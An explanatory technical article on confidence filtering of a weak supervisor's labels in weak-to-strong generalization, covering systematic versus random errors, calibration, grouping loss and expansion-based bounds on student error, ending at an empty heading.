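# Confidence filtering when a weak supervisor's errors are systematic rather than random

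## What is confidence filtering, and what makes a supervisor's errors systematic?

Confidence filtering is a way of choosing training data in machine learning. A developer starts with a large set of labels of uneven quality, each with a confidence score from its source. The developer discards the labels with low scores and trains a new model on the rest. The method doesn't require any known correct answers, which makes it attractive where they are scarce. However, it can remove only the mistakes to which the source gave low confidence.

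The setting is weak-to-strong generalization, in which a capable model learns from the labels of a less capable one. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), a study from OpenAI, proposed it as a stand-in for a future in which people may have to supervise models whose work they cannot reliably check. Since no one can test this directly yet, the study used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

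### The set-up, with science questions

SciQ, one of the 22 language datasets in that study, is a useful running example. Each item pairs a science question with one proposed answer, labeled "correct" or "incorrect". Burns and colleagues kept as many right answers as wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%.

The experimenters split each dataset in half and finetune a small pretrained model, the *weak supervisor*, on the true labels of one half. Its predictions on the other half, right or wrong, are the *weak labels*. A much larger pretrained model, the *strong student*, then trains on the weak labels. In *naive finetuning*, it trains on all of them, without filtering or correction. The student never sees the true labels of the second half. A separate copy of the large model trains on true labels, and its accuracy serves as a ceiling. The experimenters then score all three models against the true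 labels of a separate test set.

The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student accuracy − supervisor accuracy) / (ceiling accuracy − supervisor accuracy)

Suppose the small model gets 70% of the science items right, the student trained on its labels gets 78%, and the same large model trained on true labels gets 90%. The student has gained 8 of a possible 20 points, so the PGR is 0.4. A PGR of 0 means the student did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as the model trained on true labels. The PGR is noisier when the supervisor is nearly as good as the model trained on true labels. If the gap between them is 2 points, a 1-point fluctuation in the student's test score changes the PGR by 0.5.

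*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports a percentage similar to PGR, called "recovery", but measures it from the accuracy of the untrained student instead of the supervisor's. In one setting, averaged over five question-answering benchmarks that include SciQ, the supervisor scored 43.1%. The student scored 65.1% before any training, 69.3% after training on unfiltered weak labels and 73.8% after training on true labels. Recovery is 48%, while the PGR for the same numbers is 0.85, and the student would have had a PGR of 0.72 without any training. The two measures are therefore not directly comparable.

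Accuracy alone does not show how often the student repeats the supervisor's mistakes. The *copy rate* measures this as the share of items the supervisor gets wrong on which the student gives the same wrong answer. The student with 78% accuracy, for example, could reach that score by agreeing with 96% of the supervisor's right labels and repeating 64% of its wrong ones. When there are only two possible labels, any student error on an item the supervisor got wrong is a copy, but with four answer options the student could also give a different wrong answer.

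### Confidence scores and the threshold

The *confidence score* is the number the filter uses to decide which labels to keep. For the science items, the natural choice is the class probability, meaning the probability the small model gives to the label it chooses. If the model gives "correct" a probability of 0.07, the weak label is "incorrect" and the score is 0.93. In the language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained their students on the probabilities themselves (soft labels). Confidence therefore affected training even without a filter, because a target of 0.55 pulls the student only slightly away from an even split.

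The probability of a supervisor's written answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes, so it shrinks as the answer gets longer. If each token has probability 0.8, a one-token answer has probability 0.8 and a four-token answer has 0.41, though the model was equally sure at every step. The common remedy is to divide the summed log-probability by the number of tokens, which gives both answers the same score. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) uses this *length-normalised* score as its main baseline for multiple-choice questions, but keeps the plain sum as well because it also performed strongly.

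Other scores don't use token probabilities. One method puts the same question to the model many times, with some randomness in the sampling, and uses the share of the most frequent answer as the score, so eight identical answers in ten give 0.8. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) uses this method. Another method asks the model to state its confidence as a number between 0 and 100. P(True) combines a direct question with token probabilities. It shows the model its own answer, asks whether the answer is true, and uses the probability of the token "True" as the score. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) tests P(True) alongside the 0–100 question.

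It remains unsettled which of these is best. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) collects earlier comparisons with conflicting results. Tian and colleagues (2023) found stated confidence better calibrated than sampled probabilities, Ni and colleagues (2024) preferred token probabilities for less common questions, and Xiong and colleagues (2024) found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. The paper adds that the ranking can change with how it is measured, even when the answers stay the same. Confidence is *calibrated* when it matches accuracy, so that about nine in ten of the labels with a score of 0.9 are right. Because calibration describes an average, it doesn't show whether the remaining tenth are unrelated errors or one mistake repeated many times.

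None of these scores measures correctness directly. A supervisor with a firm misconception will repeat it in all ten samples, and *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes that consistency does not guarantee a correct answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, citing earlier calibration studies, make the broader criticism that scores read from a model's output are often high for confident errors and low for correct but hesitant answers.

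The filter needs a *threshold* for the score. With a threshold of 0.9, the developer keeps a science label only if the small model gave one side a probability of at least 0.9. If 4,000 of 10,000 labels pass, the *keep rate* is 40%. Many experiments instead fix the keep rate in advance. Burns and colleagues, for example, tried keeping the most confident 5% to 20% of each class. This rule depends only on the order of the scores, so it keeps the same labels even if the supervisor overstates every score by the same amount. A fixed threshold such as 0.9 also depends on the scores' values.

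Filtering also leaves the student with less data, so a fair test needs a *size-matched control*, a random draw of 4,000 labels from the same 10,000. Uzunoğlu and colleagues gave their unfiltered baseline as many examples as each filtered set.

### Two properties of an error

For filtering, the difference between "systematic" and "random" errors involves two separate properties, and an error can have either without the other. Discussions of weak supervision often treat the difference as a single scale.

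A supervisor's errors are *systematic* when they follow a pattern that the student can learn from the input. Suppose the supervisor, a small model, marks a proposed answer "correct" whenever it repeats a technical word from the question. A student that sees thousands of such labels can learn this rule and then make the same mistake on new questions. The student must be able to predict the wrong label itself, not only where errors occur. If the small model guesses on every question about genetics, the student may learn that genetics labels are unreliable, but it cannot predict each guess, so it has no wrong rule to learn.

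Whether an error is systematic depends on the student as well as the supervisor. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) summarizes the existing theory as saying that a student inherits the components of the supervisor's error that it can represent, and may filter out the rest. The same mistakes can therefore be systematic for one student and noise for another. The amount of training matters too. A small supervisor run without random sampling always gives the same item the same label, so each of its errors is strictly a function of the input, and a student could in principle learn them all. Burns and colleagues note that, with unlimited data, naive fitting should therefore end in perfect imitation and a PGR of zero. In practice, the student avoids this because it trains briefly on limited data, and some patterns are much easier to learn than others.

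The other property is whether the supervisor is confident when it errs, meaning that the wrong label's confidence score is above the threshold. This depends on which score is used and where the developer sets the threshold, not on the student. For example, an error with a score of 0.85 counts as confident at a threshold of 0.8 but not at 0.9.

Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of error.

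| | Supervisor unsure (score below the threshold) | Supervisor confident (score above the threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| **Student can predict the error from the input** | *Systematic but unsure.* On organic chemistry, a hard topic, the small model leans towards "incorrect" for every proposed answer, with a probability near 0.55. | *Confident systematic error.* The small model marks any answer that repeats a technical word from the question as "correct", with a probability of 0.95. |
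| **Student cannot predict the error from the input** | *Diffuse error.* On scattered items the small model is close to an even split and lands on the wrong side, with no common thread. | *Isolated confident error.* A fault in the data file reverses a label after the small model has scored it at 0.95. |

Filtering can catch some systematic errors, and people tend to forget this case, shown in the top left cell. Burns and colleagues give poor performance on hard examples, alongside good performance on easy ones, as a natural type of systematic error. But a model that does poorly on a topic may well have low confidence scores there, in which case the filter removes the errors even though they follow a pattern. A misleading cue, by contrast, makes the small model confident in the wrong label, so the filter keeps the error along with the good labels.

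The size of the top right cell for any real supervisor has to be measured. Burns and colleagues warn that today's small models may make different errors from people who supervise superhuman systems, and that human judgement may be much easier for those systems to imitate than a small model's output is for current students. If so, more of the supervisor's errors would count as systematic, but it would still be unclear whether people would be confident in those errors.

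### Two senses of "random"

The word "random" causes a similar confusion. In many experiments, the researcher creates the errors by reversing some true labels at random. These *random flips* don't depend on an item's content, and they are unrelated to the supervisor's confidence because the supervisor did not make them. They occur on easy and hard items alike and fill both cells of the bottom row in proportion, so a confidence threshold removes no larger a share of flipped labels than of correct ones.

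Unlike randomly flipped labels, a real model's scattered errors cluster on items where the model was close to an even split, and a confidence threshold discards those items first. These are the *diffuse errors* in the bottom left cell. A student may average out both kinds of error, but filtering can target only the diffuse ones. An experiment that uses flipped labels to represent "random error" will therefore tend to understate how much filtering can help when a supervisor's mistakes come mostly from uncertainty.

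### The vocabulary of label noise

*Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) surveys an older literature on learning from faulty labels, which describes errors by the probability T(i, j) that an item of true class i carries the label j. Noise is *uniform*, or symmetric, if every wrong label is equally likely. With an error rate τ and c classes, each wrong label then has probability τ/(c − 1), so an error rate of 30% over four classes gives each wrong class 10%. Noise is *class-dependent*, or asymmetric, if some confusions are more likely than others, as when a picture of a dog is labelled "cat" more often than "fish". In the strictest case, *pair noise*, all the errors from one class go to a single other class. Uniform and class-dependent noise both assume that the probability of each label depends only on the item's true class.

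Under *instance-dependent label noise*, that assumption no longer holds, and the probability also depends on the item x. *LaplaceConfidence* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an unrecognisable image, which is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. Burns and colleagues place their weak supervisors' errors in this class and consider them much harder to deal with than uniform noise.

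These terms only partly match the table. Uniform noise is the random flip, which belongs in the bottom row. Class-dependent noise mostly belongs there too. The student can learn that dogs are sometimes labelled "cat", but not which dogs, so its best guess is still "dog" as long as most dogs have the right label. If the wrong label became more common than the right one, the student would learn it, and the error would move to the top row. Instance-dependent noise covers the whole top row and the diffuse cell, because errors from blurred images and near-even guesses depend on the item, as errors from a misleading cue do. "Instance-dependent" is therefore not a synonym for "systematic". The scheme also doesn't include the labeller's confidence, so it has no term for the difference between the columns, on which the filter depends.

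A threshold filters labels by the supervisor's confidence (the table's columns), but the student's tendency to copy errors depends on how systematic they are (the rows). Filtering should work well against diffuse errors and against systematic errors that the supervisor makes with low confidence. If the errors that remain are mostly confident and systematic, it is an open question whether the student still gains over a size-matched control or learns the supervisor's mistake more thoroughly because fewer labels contradict it.

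## When does a confidence threshold make the kept labels cleaner?

Three numbers determine how many errors a threshold leaves in the training set: the share of labels that are wrong before filtering, the share of right labels the threshold keeps, and the share of wrong labels it keeps.

### The error rate of the kept labels

Call the share of wrong labels e, and the two keep rates k_right and k_wrong. A share (1 − e) × k_right of all labels is right and passes the threshold, and a share e × k_wrong is wrong and passes it. Together they make up the overall keep rate k:

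k = (1 − e) × k_right + e × k_wrong

Dividing the wrong labels that pass by all the labels that pass gives the error rate of the kept set:

kept error rate = e × k_wrong / k

Filtering therefore multiplies the error rate by k_wrong / k. Since k is a weighted average of k_wrong and k_right, k_wrong is below k only if it is also below k_right. So filtering lowers the error rate only if wrong labels pass less often than right ones. If both pass equally often, the error rate doesn't change, and if wrong labels pass more often, it rises.

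The same reasoning applies to any single kind of error. If it makes up a share e_j of all labels and has keep rate k_j, its share after filtering is e_j × k_j / k, where k is the overall keep rate. Its share therefore rises whenever k_j is greater than k. This can happen while the total error rate falls, and even when the error passes less often than correct labels do. For example, if correct labels pass at 60% and the overall keep rate is 53%, an error that passes at 55% makes up a larger share of the labels after filtering than before.

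Uzunoğlu and colleagues report "purity", the share of kept labels that are right, which is one minus the kept error rate. They also report their score's AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right label scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. In two mathematics settings the AUROC was almost the same, at 0.83 and 0.84, but purity was 0.69 in one and 0.95 in the other. The formula allows for this because purity also depends on how many labels were wrong before filtering and how many the filter keeps. A score that orders labels well can still leave many wrong labels in the training set if the supervisor is usually wrong.

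### A worked example

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 items and gets 8,000 right. Of the 2,000 errors, 1,500 are diffuse and 500 are systematic, and 90% of the systematic errors have high confidence. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Kind of label | Before filtering | Keep rate | After filtering | Share of all labels, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 8,000 | 60% | 4,800 | 80% → 90.1% |
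| Diffuse error | 1,500 | 5% | 75 | 15% → 1.4% |
| Systematic error | 500 | 90% | 450 | 5% → 8.5% |
| All labels | 10,000 | 53.25% | 5,325 | |

The filter cuts the error rate by half, from 20% to 9.9%. Almost all of the improvement comes from removing 1,425 diffuse errors. The filter removes only 50 systematic errors, along with 3,200 correct labels. Systematic errors now make up 8.5% of the kept labels, up from 5% before filtering, and 86% of the remaining errors, up from 25%.

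The filter reduced the number of systematic errors from 500 to 450, but their share of the labels rose because the filtered set is much smaller. A size-matched control of 5,325 randomly chosen labels would contain about 266 systematic errors and 799 diffuse ones, while the filtered set contains 450 and 75. Which set is better to train on depends on how readily the student learns each kind of error.

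The concentration is greater among the items where the systematic errors occur. Suppose that all 500 systematic errors are in a group of 800 science items whose proposed answer is wrong but repeats a technical word from the question. Because of that word, the small model labels 500 of these answers "correct". It gives the other 300 the right label, "incorrect". If these 300 pass the threshold at the usual 60% rate, the filter keeps 450 wrong labels and 180 right ones from the group, which raises the share of wrong labels from 62.5% to 71.4%. Among the remaining 9,200 items, the error rate drops from 16.3% to 1.6%. The group also grows from 8% of the original data to 12% of the kept data.

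The share of wrong labels within the group rises only if the supervisor is less sure of its right labels there than of its wrong ones. That is plausible if the technical word pulls it towards "correct" each time, but it may not be true. If 90% of both the right and the wrong labels in the group passed the threshold, the share of wrong labels there would stay at 62.5%, although the group would still make up more of the training set.

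### Groups in which confidence points the wrong way

Real classifiers do have groups like this. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied models that decline to answer when their confidence is low. They didn't train a student on the remaining answers, but the threshold selects answers in the same way it would select labels for a student. They used five image and text datasets in which models are known to rely on a misleading cue, and divided each dataset into groups by true label and presence of the cue.

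Average accuracy rose with the threshold on all five datasets, but results varied for the group with the lowest initial accuracy. On CelebA, where the task is to identify hair colour in photographs and the cue is gender, accuracy in that group fell as the threshold rose, so the model's more confident answers there were more often wrong. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge how two sentences relate and the cue is a negation word, accuracy in the worst group rose from 65% to 75% when the model answered only the half of all items on which it was most confident. Accuracy in the second-worst group rose from 77% to 95%. Results on the other three datasets were mixed.

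Jones and colleagues compared each model with a hypothetical filter that keeps the same number of right and wrong answers but spreads them over the groups at random. On the worst group, the real filter did substantially worse than the hypothetical one. The same happens in the invented example. Its filter keeps 26% of all wrong labels. If it kept 26% of them in every group, it would keep 131 wrong labels and 180 right ones among the 800 items, so 42% of the kept labels there would be wrong, compared with the actual 71%.

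They also proved a condition for when a threshold helps. A label's *margin* is its confidence, counted as positive if the label is right and negative if it is wrong, where zero confidence means an even split. A threshold of t keeps right labels with margins of at least t and wrong labels with margins of −t or below. The result holds when the margins are distributed symmetrically around their mean and the logarithm of their cumulative distribution is concave up to the mean, as in a bell curve. Raising the threshold then always improves accuracy in a group that starts at 50% or more, and always worsens it in a group that starts below 50%.

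If margins follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 1 raises the accuracy of a group that starts at 80% to 93%, but lowers the accuracy of a group that starts at 37.5%, as the 800 science items do, to 27%. Most of the second group's curve is on the wrong-label side of zero, and the ratio of wrong to correct labels grows as the threshold rises. But real margins are not always symmetric. On two of the datasets, the worst group started above 50% but had a longer tail of confident errors, and its accuracy rose and then fell as the threshold increased. The 50% mark is therefore a useful guide, but a threshold can still lower the accuracy of a group that starts above it.

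### Random flips, and what a higher threshold does

If the 2,000 errors in the example were random flips instead, they would pass the threshold as often as right labels do. At the same overall keep rate of 53.25%, the developer would keep 5,325 labels, of which about 1,065 would be wrong. The filter would discard about 3,740 right labels and leave the error rate at 20%, so the filtered set would be no better than a size-matched control.

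Raising the threshold discards the labels between the old threshold and the new one, so it makes the kept set cleaner only if those labels have a higher error rate than the ones that remain. Suppose that 30% of right labels, 1% of diffuse errors and 80% of systematic errors pass the higher threshold. The table shows the results for different mixtures of 2,000 errors. Its numbers are again illustrative, and the random flips have the same overall keep rates as the mixed case.

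| The 2,000 wrong labels | No filter | First threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All diffuse | 20% wrong | 2.0% of 4,900 | 0.8% of 2,420 |
| All random flips | 20% wrong | 20% of 5,325 | 20% of 2,815 |
| 1,500 diffuse, 500 systematic | 20% wrong | 9.9% of 5,325 | 14.7% of 2,815 |
| All systematic | 20% wrong | 27.3% of 6,600 | 40% of 4,000 |

When errors are diffuse, a stricter confidence threshold keeps fewer labels, but they are cleaner. When errors are random flips, it discards labels without making the rest cleaner. In the mixed case, the error rate falls at the first threshold and rises at the second. The first threshold removes most of the diffuse errors, so the 2,510 labels discarded at the second include only 110 wrong ones, and the systematic errors become a larger share of what remains. After the second threshold, 82% of the kept labels in the group of 800 items are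 wrong.

In the mixed case, raising the threshold can reduce the error rate only so far. Without the diffuse errors, there are 500 systematic errors and 8,000 right labels. If both passed equally often, the error rate would settle at 5.9% however high the threshold went. It can fall below that only if the supervisor is less confident in its systematic errors than in its right labels.

Evidence suggests that language models are often not much less confident in their most consistent mistakes than in their right answers. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question that a model got wrong in SciQ and in a trivia dataset. They separated the errors that all 15 samples repeated from the errors that varied. Across four models, token probability distinguished right answers from the varying errors with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.86. For the repeated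 errors, the AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.63, where 0.5 is chance. An AUROC below 0.5 means that some thresholds let through a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones.

A score based on agreement between samples did even worse on the repeated errors, at 0.36 to 0.54, largely because Tan and colleagues selected those errors by requiring unanimous samples. The result for token probability is therefore more informative. Neither result shows whether the errors are systematic.

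The relationship between confidence and correctness can reverse within a single model. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the open model Qwen3-8B with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Answers the model gave a higher probability were more likely to be correct with reasoning off, but more likely to be wrong with it on. A filter checked in one mode could therefore keep the wrong labels in the other.

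Althoubi also cites Ding (2026), who found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on a set of hard science questions even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. The figure is rough because the data came from runs by students on a graduate course, who didn't record the exact model version. Still, an error rate near 48% would be far above the 20% that readers might expect from a threshold of 0.8.

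### Why average calibration does not protect

Calibrating the scores helps with these problems on average. If the scores are calibrated, at least 90% of the labels kept at a threshold of 0.9 are correct, and filtering cannot raise the overall error rate because the discarded labels are the less accurate ones.

But this guarantee holds only for the average. Suppose the supervisor gives 10,000 items a confidence of exactly 0.9. Its labels are right for 95% of the items in a group of 9,000 and for 45% of the remaining 1,000. That makes 8,550 + 450 = 9,000 right labels, or 90%, so the score is perfectly calibrated. A threshold of 0.9 keeps every item, even though most labels in the smaller group are wrong. That group has 10% of the items but 55% of the errors.

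Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, explain how errors within one confidence level can cancel out in this way. They divide the expected squared error of a score into three parts. The *calibration loss* is the distance between the score and the average accuracy at that score. The *grouping loss* is the spread of the items' true probabilities around that average. The rest is irreducible uncertainty. In the illustration, the calibration loss is zero and the grouping loss is

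0.9 × (0.95 − 0.90)² + 0.1 × (0.45 − 0.90)² = 0.0225

The small group accounts for nine tenths of this loss. A test of average calibration would not detect it, no matter how many items the developer checked.

Recalibration, the usual remedy for overconfidence, does little to fix this. Most methods rescale the scores without changing their order, and all 10,000 items would receive the same new score. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) makes the same point about filtering in general. A filter is often limited by *ranking error*, in which wrong answers score as high as or higher than some correct ones, and rescaling rarely changes the ranking.

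In *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024) found such groups in a language model. They asked Mistral-7B for the birth dates of about 5,000 people and used agreement between its answers as the confidence score. The score was close to the actual accuracy overall and satisfactory for American and French people, but far off for almost all Indian and Chinese people. On questions about composers, standard recalibration reduced the same model's calibration loss from 3.84 to 0.18 (multiplied by 100), while the estimated grouping loss rose from 0.95 to 1.14. For birth dates, however, the estimated grouping loss fell from 0.21 to 0.01.

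A score can be calibrated and still be useless for filtering. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) notes that a predictor that always gives the average is perfectly calibrated. A supervisor that is right 80% of the time and reports 0.8 for every label would therefore be calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right labels from its wrong ones.

Protecting against the small group would take a stronger property. In *Confidence Scores Make Instance-dependent Label-noise Learning Possible*, Berthon, Han and colleagues (2020) define confidence for each item as the probability that its label is right given its input. Under that definition, the items in the small group could not all score 0.9. In practice, they propose to approximate this confidence with a network's output probabilities, which they expect to match accuracy on average, and that is the weaker property.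 Perez-Lebel and colleagues say the two properties are commonly confused in the literature.

Within-group calibration lies between the two. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced *multicalibration*, which requires a score to be calibrated in every group of a chosen family, including overlapping groups. If the family included the 1,000 items, their scores would have to average 0.45, and about 90% of any items kept by a threshold of 0.9 would have to be right. Multicalibration doesn't guarantee this for groups outside the family.

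### What an accuracy curve can show

A developer with some true labels can plot the accuracy of the kept set against the keep rate, from the strictest threshold to no threshold at all. Rabanser and Papernot compare this *accuracy–coverage curve* with the best curve possible at the supervisor's overall accuracy. If a fraction *a* of all labels is right, an ideal ranking gives 100% accuracy up to a keep rate of *a*, and *a* divided by the keep rate beyond that. The supervisor in the worked example is 80% right overall, so with an ideal ranking all 5,325 kept labels would have been right. Only 90.1% were, and the 9.9-point shortfall is due to ranking error.

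The curve also gives the keep rate of wrong labels, which is the overall keep rate times the error rate among kept labels, divided by the original error rate. In the example, this is 0.5325 × 0.0986 / 0.20, or 26%. If accuracy drops at high thresholds, as it does at the higher threshold in the mixed case, some of the supervisor's most confident labels are wrong.

But the 26% is an average of two keep rates, 5% and 90%, and the curve doesn't separate them. A supervisor whose 2,000 errors were all of one kind and passed at 26% would have the same point on its curve. Even a full curve gives only the number of confident errors at each threshold, so it would look the same if the 450 systematic errors in the example were isolated confident errors instead. One group can also get worse while the curve rises throughout. Jones and colleagues found rising average curves on all five of their datasets,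 including the one where the worst group got steadily worse.

The test result also depends on whether the weak supervisor trained on the test items. *CW-BASS v2* (Tarubinga, 2026) measured the accuracy of a model that labels image pixels, counting only labels with a confidence of at least 0.95. Of these labels, 98.4% were right on images the model had trained on, and 89.3% were right on images it had not. A curve drawn from the half of the data on which the weak supervisor trained would overstate accuracy for the same reason.

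Separate curves for each group would expose the problem in the worked example if someone had thought to look at wrong answers that repeat a technical word. Chen and colleagues instead use a decision tree to form the groups. The tree uses the language model's internal representation of each question to find sets of questions on which the model is similarly over- or underconfident. This can find groups that nobody has named, but the tree must be trained on true labels, and a developer who relies on a weak supervisor has few of them.

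## Why might a student average out random errors but learn systematic ones?

Errors that pass the filter do harm only if the student learns them. A student gives similar items similar answers, so its answer to one item also depends on the labels of similar items. It won't learn a wrong label if enough similar items are labelled correctly, which depends on how the errors are spread over the items it treats as alike.

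### Noise that leaves the best answer unchanged

Take a task with two possible labels, such as judging whether a proposed science answer is correct. Let η(x) be the probability that the true label of item x is "correct", and suppose that chance reverses each label with probability r. A recorded label of "correct" is then either a true "correct" that survived or an "incorrect" that flipped:

η̃(x) = (1 − r) η(x) + r (1 − η(x))

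Subtracting one half from both sides gives

η̃(x) − ½ = (1 − 2r) (η(x) − ½)

The best classifier answers "correct" whenever the probability is above one half. If the flip rate r is below one half, the factor (1 − 2r) is positive, so the noisy probability η̃ and the true probability η are always on the same side of one half and the best classifier stays the same. The noise only moves the probabilities closer to one half, so the student needs more labels to tell which side they are on. The number needed grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − 2r)², so a flip rate of 40% requires about nine times as many labels as a flip rate of 20%.

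If r is above one half, the factor is negative and the wrong answer fits the labels best, so more data makes the student more confident in the wrong answer. The table shows how often the majority label is wrong in a group of items that share a true label and that the student treats as alike. The last row uses the error rate from the worked example, where the small model mislabels 500 of the 800 wrong answers that repeat a technical word.

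| Flip rate in the group | 5 labels | 25 labels | 101 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |
| 62.5% | 72% | 90% | 99.5% |

The flip rate can vary from item to item. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) proved that the best classifier stays the same if the rate is below one half on every item and doesn't depend on the true label. They also proved that if the highest flip rate is ρ_max, the student's excess error on true labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ_max) times its excess error on the noisy ones. This factor is 1.7 for a maximum of 20% and 10 for a maximum of 45%. The result assumes a flexible student, and may fail for one that can represent only a restricted set of classifiers.

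It also matters that both labels flip at the same rate. Suppose that only "incorrect" labels flip, at a rate of 40%. The noisy probability is above one half whenever η is above 1/6, so "correct" would look like the better answer even for an item with a one-in-four chance of being correct. *Bayes classifier cannot be learned from noisy responses with unknown noise rates* (2023) proves that when noise depends only on the true class and the flip rates are unknown, the labels determine the best classifier only if there are two classes and both are equally common.

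### A supervisor without random noise

These results don't apply directly to a weak model because, as Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, no outside process corrupts its labels. The model gives each item a fixed label, so each item's flip rate is either 0 or 1.

Averaging is still possible because the student doesn't tell every item apart. What it learns depends on the error rate within each group of items it treats as alike, and that rate can differ between students trained on the same labels. Suppose half of the 10,000 proposed answers in the worked example are wrong, and the 1,500 diffuse errors are spread evenly over the 9,200 items outside the technical-word group. One student treats all 5,000 wrong answers alike. About 1,185 of them (24%) have the wrong label, so the student learns to reject them all, including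 those that repeat a technical word. Another student treats the 800 answers with a technical word as a separate group. In that group, 62.5% of the labels are wrong, so this student learns to accept those answers.

The same filter lowers the error rate among wrong answers from 24% to 17% for the first student, but raises the error rate in the technical-word group to 71.4% for the second.

Li and Cai give an exact version of this idea for a student that fits the closest linear function to its labels, with squared error and unlimited data. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent, e_in, and a part that it cannot, e_out. Then

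supervisor's error = ‖e_in‖² + ‖e_out‖²

student's error = A + ‖e_in‖²

where A is the squared size of whatever the student cannot represent in the truth itself. The student beats its supervisor only if ‖e_out‖² is greater than A. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the large error lies within what the student can represent. A more expressive student has a smaller A, but it also filters out less of the supervisor's error.

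### Correction by neighbouring items

Lang and colleagues explain the student's advantage through neighbouring items. In their example, a crude supervisor labels a film review "positive" if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", "negative" if the reverse is true, and otherwise gives no label. A student that only weighs individual words can copy this rule exactly and learn nothing else. A student that uses a pretrained representation of whole sentences has more trouble telling a review that contains "incredible" from a paraphrase that avoids the word.

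Such a student can improve on its supervisor in two ways. In *pseudolabel correction*, it is more accurate than the weak labels on the items the supervisor labeled. In *coverage expansion*, it does well on items where the supervisor abstained, even though it never trained on them.

Both effects depend on a condition called *expansion*. Let N(U) be the neighbours of a set of items U, for instance all their fluent paraphrases. For two sets of items A and B, the data satisfy (c, q)-expansion if every subset U that makes up more than a share q of B has

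P(N(U) | A) > c × P(U | B)

In words, the neighbours of any large enough part of B make up a share of A that is more than c times that part's share of B. For pseudolabel correction, B is the set of correctly labelled items in one class and A is the set of mislabelled ones. Suppose the student is *robust*, meaning it gives neighbours the same answer. If it is right on 90% of the correctly labelled items and c is 0.8, it must also be right on at least 72% of the mislabelled ones. It cannot copy more of the supervisor's mistakes without also getting correctly labelled neighbours of those items wrong.

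Lang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the student's error. For a fully robust student that fits the labels reasonably well, in a class where the supervisor's error rate α is below one half,

student's error ≤ disagreement with the weak labels + α (1 − 3c/2)

With α at 20%, c at 0.8 and 20% disagreement, the bound is 16%, which is below the supervisor's error. If c were 0, the bound would be 40%, which is just the sum of α and the disagreement rate. A similar result holds under a weaker form of robustness, in which the student gives most items the same label as most of their neighbours.

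One test of the theory used film reviews from IMDb, with a linear classifier on sentence representations as the student. On negative reviews, the estimated c was 0.85, and the student mislabeled 4% while the rule mislabeled 11%. On positive reviews, the estimated c was only 0.50, and the student mislabeled 35% while the rule mislabeled 33%. The bound predicted that the student would correct the rule's errors on negative reviews but not on positive ones. The evidence is limited because it comes from one dataset and the search for the worst-expanding subset was heuristic.

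*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024) attributes expansion to "overlap" items, which contain both easy patterns that the weak supervisor can use and harder patterns that only the student can use. A confident systematic error may have few overlap items among its neighbours. For example, paraphrases of a science item usually keep its technical word, so the neighbours of a mislabelled item are mostly mislabelled too.

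### Filtering as a form of abstention

A confidence filter turns a supervisor that labels every item into one that abstains when it is unsure. Lang and colleagues therefore count a language model's low-confidence answers as abstentions. Filtering changes which of an item's neighbours have labels, which can help or hurt the student.

Suppose there are ten paraphrases of one science item, the threshold is 0.9, and the student gives all ten the most common label among those it sees.

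| The supervisor's labels, with confidence | Student without a filter | Labels kept | Student with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right (0.70), 4 wrong (0.95) | All ten right | 4 wrong | All ten wrong |
| 4 right (0.95), 6 wrong (0.55) | All ten wrong | 4 right | All ten right |
| 7 right (0.70), 3 wrong (0.60) | All ten right | None | Depends on other items and pretraining |
| 10 wrong (0.95) | All ten wrong | 10 wrong | All ten wrong |

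In the first row, the filter removes the correct neighbours that would have corrected four high-confidence errors. In the second, it removes six low-confidence errors, and the student correctly infers the missing labels from the four that remain. In the third, it discards a whole neighbourhood, so the student must rely on more distant items or on what it has already learned. Neither effect can occur in the last row.

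For items without labels, Lang and colleagues bound the error of a fully robust student by the larger of q and

(d − cα) / (c (1 − 2α))

Here d is the student's disagreement with the kept labels, α is the error rate of those labels, and c measures expansion from the unlabelled items to both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled ones. If α is 10% and d is 12%, this expression is about 6% when c is 0.8 and 25% when c is 0.4. A filter that produces cleaner labels can therefore weaken the guarantee if the discarded items have few neighbours among the kept ones.

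In the film-review test, the student was wrong on 16% of the negative and 29% of the positive reviews that the rule left unlabelled, well below the 50% expected from guessing. But the rule skipped these reviews because they lacked a particular word, not because they were hard to classify. A confidence filter discards items that are hard for the supervisor to label, and these may differ more from the items it keeps.

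### What the labels alone cannot settle

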